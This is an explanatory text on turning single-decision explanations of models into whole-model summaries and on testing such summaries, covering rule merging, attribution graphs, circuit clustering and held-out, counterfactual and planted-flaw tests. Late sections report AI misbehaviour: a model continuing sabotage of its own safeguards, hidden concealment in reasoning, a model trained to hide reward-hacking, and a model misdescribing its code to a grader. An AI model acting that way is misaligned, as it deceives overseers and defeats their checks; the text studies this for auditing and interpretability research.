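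A person still has to interpret each cluster and confirm the interpretation by changing the image. A strategy the model uses only a few times may not form a cluster.

### Merging rules

Explanations in the form of rules have no scores to average. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, combine them by repeated merging:

1. Start with one rule for each explained decision.
2. Find the two sets of rules whose coverage overlaps most, measured as the number of cases both cover divided by the number at least one covers.
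3. If rules from the two sets give the same output for a case, join them. The joined rule keeps only conditions on features that both rules mention, and widens those conditions to include both.
4. If the rules give different outputs, narrow the less accurate one to reduce the overlap.
5. Accept the merged set if it does at least as well on a criterion that rewards both accuracy and short rules. Otherwise, try the next pair.
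6. When no merge helps, keep the most accurate rules and discard the rest.

Merging two rules that are always correct can produce one that isn't. In the loan example, "new customer with a high income" and "high income and good repayment record" both guarantee approval. Income is the only feature they share, so the merged rule is "high income", which is right for only 75% of the applicants it covers. This is the same false rule that the reviewer inferred from new customers' files. The criterion for accepting merges may reject this rule, depending on how much loss of accuracy it allows in exchange for a shorter rule.

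Setzu and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It reduced 1,515 rules to six, which matched the model's predictions in about 86% of test cases. The unmerged rules matched only 66%. But a small decision tree trained directly on the model's outputs matched 89% with 30 rules. If a reviewer can run the model on enough cases, a directly trained tree may imitate it at least as well as merged rules do. Merging is more useful when the reviewer has only the explanations.

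Even six rules can be hard to read, because some of them conflict. One predicts that men aged 43 or under with fewer than four prior offences, no record of reoffending and a light charge will not reoffend. Another predicts that people with fewer than four prior offences and almost no past time in prison will reoffend. If a defendant fits both descriptions, the more accurate rule applies, so a reader cannot rely on either rule alone.

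### Keeping a few simple models

Some explanations, such as LIME's weighted sums, are small models that can make predictions. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps a few of these. Its method resembles LIME's submodular pick, but it chooses explanations by how well they predict the original model's outputs instead of by which features they include.

Let S be the set of simple models to keep, n the number of cases, and eᵢⱼ the error of simple model i on case j. The researchers use two measures:

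coverage(S) = share of cases j for which some i in S has eᵢⱼ ≤ ε

loss(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ min over i in S of eᵢⱼ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error. At each step, the algorithm adds the simple model that most improves coverage, loss or a mixture of the two. In tests on 12 datasets, as few as five simple models often approximated the original model about as well as the full set of 500.

Both measures use whichever simple model is best for each case, which can make a set look better than it is. In the loan example, "approve if income is high" and "approve if the repayment record is good" are each right for six of the eight kinds of applicant, and at least one of them is right for every applicant, so their coverage is 100%. But "approve everyone" and "decline everyone" also have a coverage of 100%, although that pair contains no information about the model. The first pair is useful if the reader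 also knows that the income rule applies to new customers and the repayment rule to existing ones.

Seppäläinen and colleagues assign each new case the simple model that fits the most similar earlier case, a method they acknowledge has obvious limitations. Their main comparisons use held-out decisions, so the results reflect any mistakes in the assignment. On an income dataset, one weighted sum for everyone matched the original model more closely on new cases than the full set of local explanations did. However, its error was acceptable for only about 60% of the cases used to build the summary.

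## Combining circuits found on single prompts

Every loan explanation scores the same three features, so a reviewer can line up the explanations and add their scores. Attribution graphs are harder to combine. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and the next prompt may activate a different few hundred. Before combining graphs, a researcher needs to know which parts of one graph could appear in another and whether a recurring part has the same function each time.

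### How researchers build a graph for one prompt

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in six steps:

1. Train a replacement for the MLP blocks, made of features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. This happens once per model.
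2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. Freeze these patterns, along with the factors that rescale the model's internal activity.
3. Add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the replacement's activity and the original's.
4. Calculate the strength of each connection. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

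   A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

   where a(s) is the activity of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight between the two features. Because step 2 froze everything else, the effects on t simply add up.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Group features that play the same role, such as several features for the word "digital", into one "supernode".

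After step 3, the adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model because the error nodes guarantee it, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Without error nodes and frozen attention, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

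Experiments on the original model give independent evidence. The researchers suppressed one feature at a time and measured how other features responded. The graphs ranked these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When the researchers made the same change in the adjusted replacement model and the original, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers.

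### What a graph leaves out

The weights between features depend partly on the frozen attention patterns, so they can change with the prompt. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. Graphs of a thousand similar questions would probably all lack that step, so combining them would not supply it.

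Graphs also show only active features, but a feature can matter because it is switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for Michael Jordan alone would not have included the suppressed features.

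A third problem is that the replacement model may split one concept into many narrow features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Someone counting how often individual features recur could conclude that the model uses twelve mechanisms when it may use only one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

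Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", which support claims that the model sometimes works in a certain way. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word that the model had planned before it began the line. It is hard to tell from this how often the model plans, because in the other half it may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. They also warn that finding no problem in the graphs would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, since the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

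### Weights that stay the same on every prompt

Part of each connection between features is the same for every prompt. Every feature writes to a shared channel that runs through the model, and later features read from it. This fixed part of the connection, the "virtual weight" V(s→t), measures how well what feature s writes matches what a later feature t reads. A map of these weights would therefore seem to be the whole-model explanation that single-prompt graphs lack.

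Ameisen and colleagues found most of this map hard to read. Millions of features share the channel, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. If two features are never active together, that weight can be large without ever affecting an output. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

To filter out such connections, the researchers multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

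adjusted weight = V(s→t) × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

Here E is the average over a large collection of text. After this adjustment, many more of the top connections made sense. Unlike the original weights, the adjusted weights depend on the choice of text. The formula also hides suppression. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero however strong the effect. Neither version includes effects that pass through attention.

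The map was much clearer for addition. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so the researchers could run the model on every one and plot when each feature was active. They kept the features that were active on at least ten of the problems, and most of the connections between them were interpretable. Some features respond to one of the numbers being added. These feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup table features feed others that represent properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. The graph for 36 + 59 was one instance of this pattern.

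A short argument shows why the model needs the intermediate step. Before a feature decides whether to become active, it adds up its inputs, so its total for a + b has the form p(a) + q(b), and it becomes active if the total is above zero. It follows that

total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both totals on the left to be positive. At least one total on the right would then also be positive, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. No feature of this type can recognise a sum in one step, whatever its weights. This argument is based on structure, so it holds for every input and requires no testing.

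The complete plots also revealed mistakes in labels based on examples. The researchers had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for sums ending in 5, because a 5 came next in the texts they had looked at. They expect such errors to be worse for concepts like refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

### One task, several families of circuits

Researchers who can't map a whole model can trace many prompts and look for patterns. Franco, Tassis and colleagues did this in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They used indirect object identification, a standard test task in which a model given a text like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". Their 3,000 prompts covered 15 wordings and two orders of the names, with 100 examples of each combination. In each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M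 and Gemma-2 2B), they traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly.

The method explains why the model attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. It starts from the parts of the model that directly promote the right name. For each attention head involved (a unit that moves one kind of information between positions), it looks for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does. It then traces those signals to their sources and repeats the process back to the start of the network.

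To compare two circuits A and B, the researchers list the parts of each and calculate the Jaccard distance:

distance(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. Average-linkage clustering then starts with each prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average.

Suppose the loan model checks customer status and then reads either income or repayment record. Its circuit is {status, income} for every new customer and {status, record} for every existing one. The distance between circuits is 0 within each group and 2/3 across groups, so clustering finds the two groups. If we instead summarized all eight decisions by keeping only the checks used in more than half of them, we would be left with customer status, which predicts nothing by itself.

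Franco and colleagues found no single circuit for the task in any of the three models, but they did find families of similar circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits grouped by the order of the names in the prompt. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by the prompt's wording. Gemma-2 2B showed only a weak tendency either way, and its circuits for prompts with the same wording differed from each other nearly as much as its circuits did in general. The families were most distinct when the comparison included which signal passed along each connection, and less distinct when it covered only the components or the connections.

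For each family, the researchers choose as representative the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. They traced this circuit on a real prompt, so unlike an average, it cannot mix parts that never work together. But it doesn't show how much the family varies. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits differ widely even for the same wording, so one representative is a poor predictor of the circuit for a new prompt.

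### Different circuits that do the same work

Two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later must complete A B C with D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Someone comparing only their structure would probably conclude that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

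The researchers then ran each circuit on tokens from the other bands. Connections found in only one band's circuits also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their explanation is that a network contains several routes for the same information. An algorithm that removes connections one by one has to keep some route, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

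The same tests did detect a real difference when there was one. The researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

These results don't refute Franco and colleagues, because Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components, not the signals inside them. A later version of Franco and colleagues' study, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reports that the same attention heads receive systematically different signals in different families, and that prompts in different languages reuse components but often not signals. These differences in signals are better evidence of separate mechanisms than differences in structure are. Swapping circuits between families and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

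Some differences between circuits come from the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that a part's importance varies from prompt to prompt, and researchers average it over a limited sample. They then apply a cutoff, so a small difference in the average can add a part to the circuit or remove it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a method whose circuits change less when the prompts are resampled. The paper still finds distinct circuits for different prompt templates and recommends analysing each template separately.

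The circuit found also depends on the analyst's settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the analysis under many settings and records how often each connection appears, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the settings and from noise. But a stable core may not always exist. In a study of one model and one task, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) used only settings from published work and found that the resulting circuits were functionally uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance agreement. Their structures were still more alike than those of random circuits of the same size. Different circuits only sometimes perform the same function, so a researcher has to test whether they do before merging them.

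### Units that recur and units that are specific

The size of the units also affects what a combined circuit can show. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) with individual neurons. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, school science questions and the task of identifying the indirect object. For each task, they traced 1,000 prompts and took the 10% of units with the highest scores as each prompt's circuit. The consensus circuit S consists of the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the consensus:

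reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

They also removed each task's consensus circuit from the model and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and the others. The specificity gap is the loss from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit. The table gives the results for EAP-IG, which estimates how the output would change if a unit's activity came from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer.

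| | Large components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |

Large components recur from prompt to prompt, but they reveal little about the task. Removing an unrelated task's circuit did almost as much damage to a task as removing its own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The model seems to need these components for almost any task.

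Neurons show the reverse pattern. Removing a task's consensus neurons hurt that task far more than the others, but these neurons made up only a small part of the circuit on any one prompt. A reuse of 3.9% is still well above chance, since circuits of randomly chosen neurons would have almost no neuron in common half the time. The few recurring neurons therefore support the claim that the model relies on them for this task, but not that they describe how it does the task, because about 96% of a typical prompt's circuit lies outside the consensus.

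The exception was the indirect object task, where removing the consensus neurons had no effect on accuracy. Franco and colleagues found several families of circuits for this task. That may partly explain the result, because a neuron that matters only to a family covering a third of the prompts cannot reach the 50% threshold.

Reuse depends heavily on the threshold. In the loan program, a threshold of 50% puts all three checks in the consensus, and reuse is 100%. At 60%, only customer status remains, and reuse falls to 50%. In Li and Subramani's experiments, average reuse for large components fell to 38.5% when a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit. For neurons, reuse was effectively zero by 85%.

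The choice of method matters even more. A second method, RelP, showed the same contrast between components and neurons. But for the same task, the component circuits from RelP and EAP-IG had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Researchers designed sparse autoencoder features to stand for single concepts. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

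### Pooling graphs over rephrased prompts

A more modest approach keeps the question fixed and varies only its wording. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) provides a tool for this. Its main method edits one fact in a model, for instance so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compares the attribution graphs before and after the edit. The features that change most are candidates for carrying the fact.

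To pool the results over m phrasings, the tool adds up a feature's scores at all positions in each prompt and divides by that prompt's median score. It drops features that become more active on some phrasings and less active on others. If Φᵢ(p) is the resulting score of feature i on prompt p, the pooled score is

pooled score = [ (1/m) Σₚ Φᵢ(p)^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

The researchers use two values of ρ. A value of 1/2, called "breadth", favours features that recur across phrasings, and a value of 2, called "peak", favours features that score very highly on at least one phrasing. Suppose that on four phrasings, one feature scores 1 every time, while another scores 4 once and 0 otherwise. The first has a pooled score of 1 under both settings. The second has a pooled score of 0.25 under breadth and 2 under peak, so the ranking reverses. Friedman and Song release this tool without evaluating it, so it is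 unclear which setting better identifies the features that matter.

Their comparison of 25 edits shows that frequent recurrence can be a warning sign. One feature ranked near the top for 12 edits to unrelated facts, and the texts that activated it had no clear theme. The researchers suspect that it reflects the editing procedure. Another feature, which responds to phrases such as "at Paris", ranked near the top for all four edits about France and no others, so its recurrence, unlike the first feature's, is evidence about what the model knows.

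Pooling individual features also works poorly when one concept is split across several features. If each phrasing activates a different "during" feature, none of them gets a high breadth score. Grouping features by role before counting would help, but in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues had to do this by hand because no automatic method was good enough. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features using descriptions of them. The model produced a group for the intermediate step on 97 of 100 prompts that require one, like the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

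This lets researchers count how often a step occurs, which they cannot do from a handful of hand-made diagrams. However, the count describes only the graphs, and researchers would need to experiment on the original model to confirm that the step matters to the answer. The groups also depend on the feature descriptions, which can be wrong. Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out interesting ones for people to review. This is a good way to find unexpected mechanisms, but not to measure how common they are.

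### Units taken from the model's own weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find units that are valid for every input. They divide up the model's parameters, the learned numbers that stay the same whatever the prompt, instead of its activity. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ U(c) V(c)ᵀ

Part c detects one pattern of activity, V(c), and writes another, U(c), in response. The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 parts in use. Only a small fraction of them are needed for any one input.

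Such parts can reproduce the model's outputs without explaining how it works. For example, one could invent a separate part for each training prompt that gives the right output on that prompt and is ignored on all others, which would amount to a lookup table. The researchers therefore also require that, on each input, removing the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output much. During training, a search algorithm looks for the combinations that change the output most.

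This condition is what would allow explanations of single prompts to be combined. Let f(x | S) be the output for input x when the model uses only the parts in S. If S₁ explains the output for x₁ and S₂ explains the output for x₂, then the two sets together should explain both:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

The loan model shows how this can fail. "Approve if income is high" gives the right decision for every new customer, and "approve if the repayment record is good" does so for every existing one. Combined, the rules wrongly approve a new customer with a low income and a good record, because the second rule is only correct for existing customers. If each rule also includes which customers it applies to, neither affects decisions about the other group, and the two combine into the correct rule for the whole model.

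The same thing happened in the language model. After the text "< u , v", it gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. A graph of 14 parts reproduced this prediction when the researchers removed all the other parts. But the prediction failed completely when the search algorithm chose which of the other parts to leave in. The small graph showed some of the main pathways, but it could not safely be merged with other explanations.

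The full set of parts meets the stricter condition only to a degree. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is necessary. Demanding too much could rule out sensible explanations, because an extreme combination of parts can exploit random noise that never matters in practice. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the combinations people are likely to use.

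Like other attribution graphs, their graphs of these parts show how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The parts are the same for every prompt, but the researchers have traced how they interact for only a few behaviours of one small model. Anyone who merges the explanations of two prompts can at least check the result by running the model on both prompts with only the combined parts and seeing whether its outputs stay the same.

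## Testing the summary on decisions it was not built from

People build a summary to fit the decisions they have explained, so its agreement with those decisions is weak evidence that it fits others. A stronger test is to use the summary to predict decisions its builder has not seen.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out decisions | The summary is accurate for cases like those in the test | Rare cases, other populations, and whether the summary names the right features |
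| Predict the effect of changed inputs | The model reacts to features as the summary implies | Changes that nobody tried |
| Search for counterexamples | This search found none | What a better search would find |
| Plant a known flaw | The method can find flaws of that kind | Flaws of other kinds |

### Predicting held-out decisions

Held-out decisions are decisions the reviewer sets aside while building the summary. The reviewer writes down what the summary predicts for each one, then compares the predictions with the model's outputs. A prediction is correct if it matches what the model decided, even if the model's decision was a bad one.

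Some summaries cannot be tested this way directly. A chart that ranks income first, repayment record second and customer status third does not predict the decision in any individual case, so someone first has to turn it into a rule.

Suppose a summary of a larger loan model correctly predicts 190 of 200 held-out decisions, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. But if the model approves 90% of applicants, someone could get about 180 right by always guessing "approve".

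The score also doesn't show which decisions the summary gets wrong. If the sample contains 180 approvals and 20 refusals, the ten errors could all be refusals that the summary predicted as approvals, or all be approvals that it predicted as refusals.

| | Ten missed refusals | Ten false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Refusals the summary predicts | 10 | 30 |
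| Predicted refusals that are right | 10 of 10 | 20 of 30 |
| Actual refusals it predicts | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

If the summary misses ten refusals, it differs from the constant guess on ten applicants and is right about all of them. Chance would produce a result this uneven about once in 500 tries. If it instead makes ten false refusals, the two differ on 30 applicants and the summary is right about 20. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A score of 95% is therefore good evidence of an improvement in the first case but weak evidence in the second. A reviewer who cares about refusals should hold out more of them and report the two kinds of decision separately, because catching ten out of 20 refusals is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.

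Held-out decisions also have to come from the population the claim covers. Held-out files from new customers would only have confirmed the reviewer's mistaken rule about income.

A held-out set also becomes a less reliable test once the reviewer uses it to revise the summary. If the reviewer studies the ten errors, adds a clause that fixes them and scores the summary again on the same 200 decisions, the score will rise even if the clause is useless elsewhere. Testing the revised summary therefore requires new decisions that the reviewer did not use to revise it.

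Some published measures of faithfulness do not test the summary at all. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) summarises models that classify time series, such as heart recordings. It fits a simple model around each of a sample of recordings, merges similar patterns across them, and lists the typical patterns for each class. It measures the faithfulness of the whole summary by the average fit of the simple models, and reports that this average stays stable however heavily it merges the patterns. But it fits the simple models before merging anything, so a stable average is little evidence of how much the merging lost. In the loan example, "approve if income is high" fits perfectly around every new customer, as long as the altered copies are also new customers. The average fit is then 100%, even though the rule is wrong about a quarter of all applicants.

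### Predicting the effect of changed inputs

A summary can predict decisions well while naming the wrong feature. If most high earners in a town live in one district, a rule about the district may predict held-out decisions nearly as well as a rule about income. Changing only the district on one application and running the model again would tell the two rules apart.

The loan example allows 24 tests of this type, because each of the eight kinds of applicant has three features to change. The mistaken income rule predicts that every change to income will reverse the decision and that no other change will.

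| Feature changed | Reversals the income rule predicts | Reversals that occur | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Repayment record | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Customer status | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 |

The rule correctly predicts the effect of 12 of the 24 changes, no better than chance, even though it correctly predicts 75% of the decisions. This test could also have shown the reviewer who had only new customers' files that the income rule was wrong. Changing the status on those four applications reverses two of the decisions, which could not happen if the income rule were correct.

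Changing one feature at a time misses effects that appear only when two features change together. An altered application may also look unlike any real one, and Slack and colleagues showed that a model can behave differently when it detects such inputs, so the reviewer should keep the altered cases realistic.

### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests are inefficient when a summary is nearly right, because a sample can easily miss its rare errors. The reviewer can instead test cases on which two plausible summaries disagree. "Income decides" and "repayment record decides" give different answers for only four kinds of applicant. Running the model on those four shows that both summaries are wrong, because the model decides by income for the two kinds who are new customers and by repayment record for the two who are existing customers.

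A counterexample found this way doesn't show how often the rule fails. If the search finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how good the search was.

A targeted search can also find conditions in which a model behaves worse than a reassuring average suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company gave to a limited group of partners in April, reports that the model took fewer unwanted high-stakes actions than its predecessor. But when outside evaluators started Mythos Preview partway through transcripts that showed it sabotaging its own safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Any general claim about the model's restraint has to account for that condition.

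### Planting a known flaw

The tests so far check a summary, but researchers can also check the method that produced it by planting a flaw in a model. A researcher trains the model to have a known fault, gives the model to people who don't know what the fault is, and sees whether the explanations lead them to it.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations were ineffective at revealing a model's reliance on an artefact when the user did not already suspect it. They trained image models that verifiably relied on an artefact in the training pictures, then tested feature attributions, scores for concepts that people had named, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. The explanations were especially ineffective when the artefact was something like a blurred background, which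 does not stand out as an object. A heatmap that highlights the background looks much the same whether the model relies on the scenery or on the blur.

Feature attributions also pointed to artefacts in models that did not rely on them. A fair test therefore includes models without planted flaws, because a method that flags every model as flawed would pass a test that used only flawed models.

Investigators had more success in a later experiment on a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that rewards models during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. The three with access to the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams analysed internal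 features, searched the training data and tried to provoke the behaviour, so their success cannot be credited to explanations alone.

The detection rate on planted faults helps a reviewer judge how much it means when a method finds nothing. Suppose one in ten models of some type has a certain fault, and a method raises a false alarm on one in ten clean models. If the method finds 80% of planted faults and reports nothing about a new model, the chance that the model has the fault drops from 10% to about 2%. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance drops only to 9%. These figures hold only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic because a fault that someone trains in on purpose can be unusually strong and consistent.

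### Rules for language models that judge text

Companies increasingly use language models to judge other text, for instance to flag harmful requests. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, present GloVE, a method that turns explanations of single verdicts into rules for the whole judge:

1. A separate language model suggests concepts that speak for and against the judge's verdict on a prompt.
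2. LIME finds the words that influenced the verdict most, and a language model discards any concept that those words do not support.
3. The remaining concepts form an explanation with two sides. When a judge wrongly flagged a question about removing the heads of fish for cooking, the explanation was "harmful" because of the cutting off of heads, despite the culinary context.
4. GloVE groups similar concepts from many explanations and has a language model propose labels for each group. Another program estimates which label the most concepts in the group imply.
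5. The merged concepts become rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B".

The checks in steps 2 and 4 concern the words and labels. The researchers separately measured how well the finished rules predict the judge's verdicts, for two judges on seven datasets. Agreement ranged from 57% to 98%. The main text doesn't say that the rules were tested on different prompts from those used to build them, so these figures may partly reflect how well the rules fit the prompts they were built from.

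Base rates also complicate these results. Agreement reached 95% or more on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests. If a judge flags nearly everything in a dataset, a rule that flags every request will agree with it almost every time, even if the rule reveals nothing about how the judge decides. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, agreement was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other.

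Gajcin and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision P, here the share of predictions of a given verdict that are right, with recall R, the share of those verdicts that the rules predict:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On XSTest, an older method called GELPE matched 63% of the judge LlamaGuard's verdicts, compared with 60% for GloVE. But GELPE's F1 was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, so it was almost useless for predicting one of the two verdicts.

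The researchers then altered the prompts, and counted it in GloVE's favour that its rules stayed accurate. This can be a bad sign for a summary of a judge. When they pasted unrelated text around prompts from one dataset, the accuracy of the judge Granite Guardian fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by four. On the full dataset, the two had been about equally accurate and had disagreed on 17% of prompts. If they were also equally accurate on the sample before the change, they must have disagreed on at least about a third of the altered prompts. The rules would then describe Granite Guardian less well than before, even though they may have become the better judge. A test on altered inputs should score a summary by how well it matches what the model does, including the model's mistakes.

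People did not get much help from the rules either. In a study with 18 colleagues, each participant saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group got 60% right and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would get about 50%. If the groups were equal in size, each made 90 predictions, and a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from 50% to 70%. Every participant saw rules, so the study cannot show whether either set helped. Participants nevertheless rated GloVE's rules as more useful, which is a reason to measure predictions as well as opinions.

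### Predicting a model from its stated reasons

We can test a language model's explanations of its own answers in the same way. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they cannot, its explanation was a poor guide to its behavior. In the paper's tests, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and the more plausible explanations were no more reliable.

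Newer models do better on average. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues compared how well a predictor did with and without a model's stated reasons, a comparison missing from the GloVE study. The reasons improved predictions for the models they tested, and helped more than explanations written by other models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

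Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's written reasoning as generally predictive of its actions. But when Anthropic's researchers examined unwanted actions, they regularly found internal features for rule violation or concealment at moments when the written reasoning gave no clear sign of either. Predictions could therefore improve on average and still fail on the decisions an overseer may care most about.

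A false account can also mislead the person who checks the test results. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's descriptions of its solutions made the grader seem wrong, but a closer look at the code showed that the numbers in those descriptions differed materially from the numbers in the code.

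### Validation in banks

Banks were testing models of borrowers long before explainable AI became a field. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency described the main parts of validation in guidance called SR 11-7. Validators check whether the model's design is sound, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with real outcomes. This comparison includes back-testing on a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Under the guidance, validators should also be somewhat independent of developers. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority made independent validation one of its five principles for managing model risk, which took effect in May 2024.

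Back-testing resembles a held-out test, but it compares the model's decisions with real outcomes, such as whether the people it approved repaid their loans. The tests in this section compare a summary with the model. A lender needs both kinds of test, because a summary may predict every decision of a model that is bad at picking borrowers, or name the wrong features for a model that is good at it.

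The bank's practices still apply here. Someone other than the summary's author should test it, and keep testing it while the model is in use, because retraining can make a correct summary false.

### Joining several kinds of evidence before release

Developers cannot reduce a large language model to a few rules, so they base claims about its general behaviour on several kinds of evidence, much of which they publish in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 combines automated audits covering thousands of transcripts with case studies of particular behaviours, such as unexpected switches of language. It also draws on trial use by staff and some customers, and on internal analysis with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features. A case study can prove that a behaviour occurs, internal analysis can suggest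 what causes it, and audits and trial use give some idea of how common it is.

These assessments include a rough counterpart to held-out decisions. Anthropic reports that, apart from the review of training itself, none of its alignment tests for Mythos Preview used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as the model's training. A later correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction, clarifying which tests the company built after training. It adds that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

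Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) arranges such evidence claim by claim. One claim is that severe, undiscovered misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Four lines of argument support the claim, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the models' actual training and the alignment assessment. Each supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

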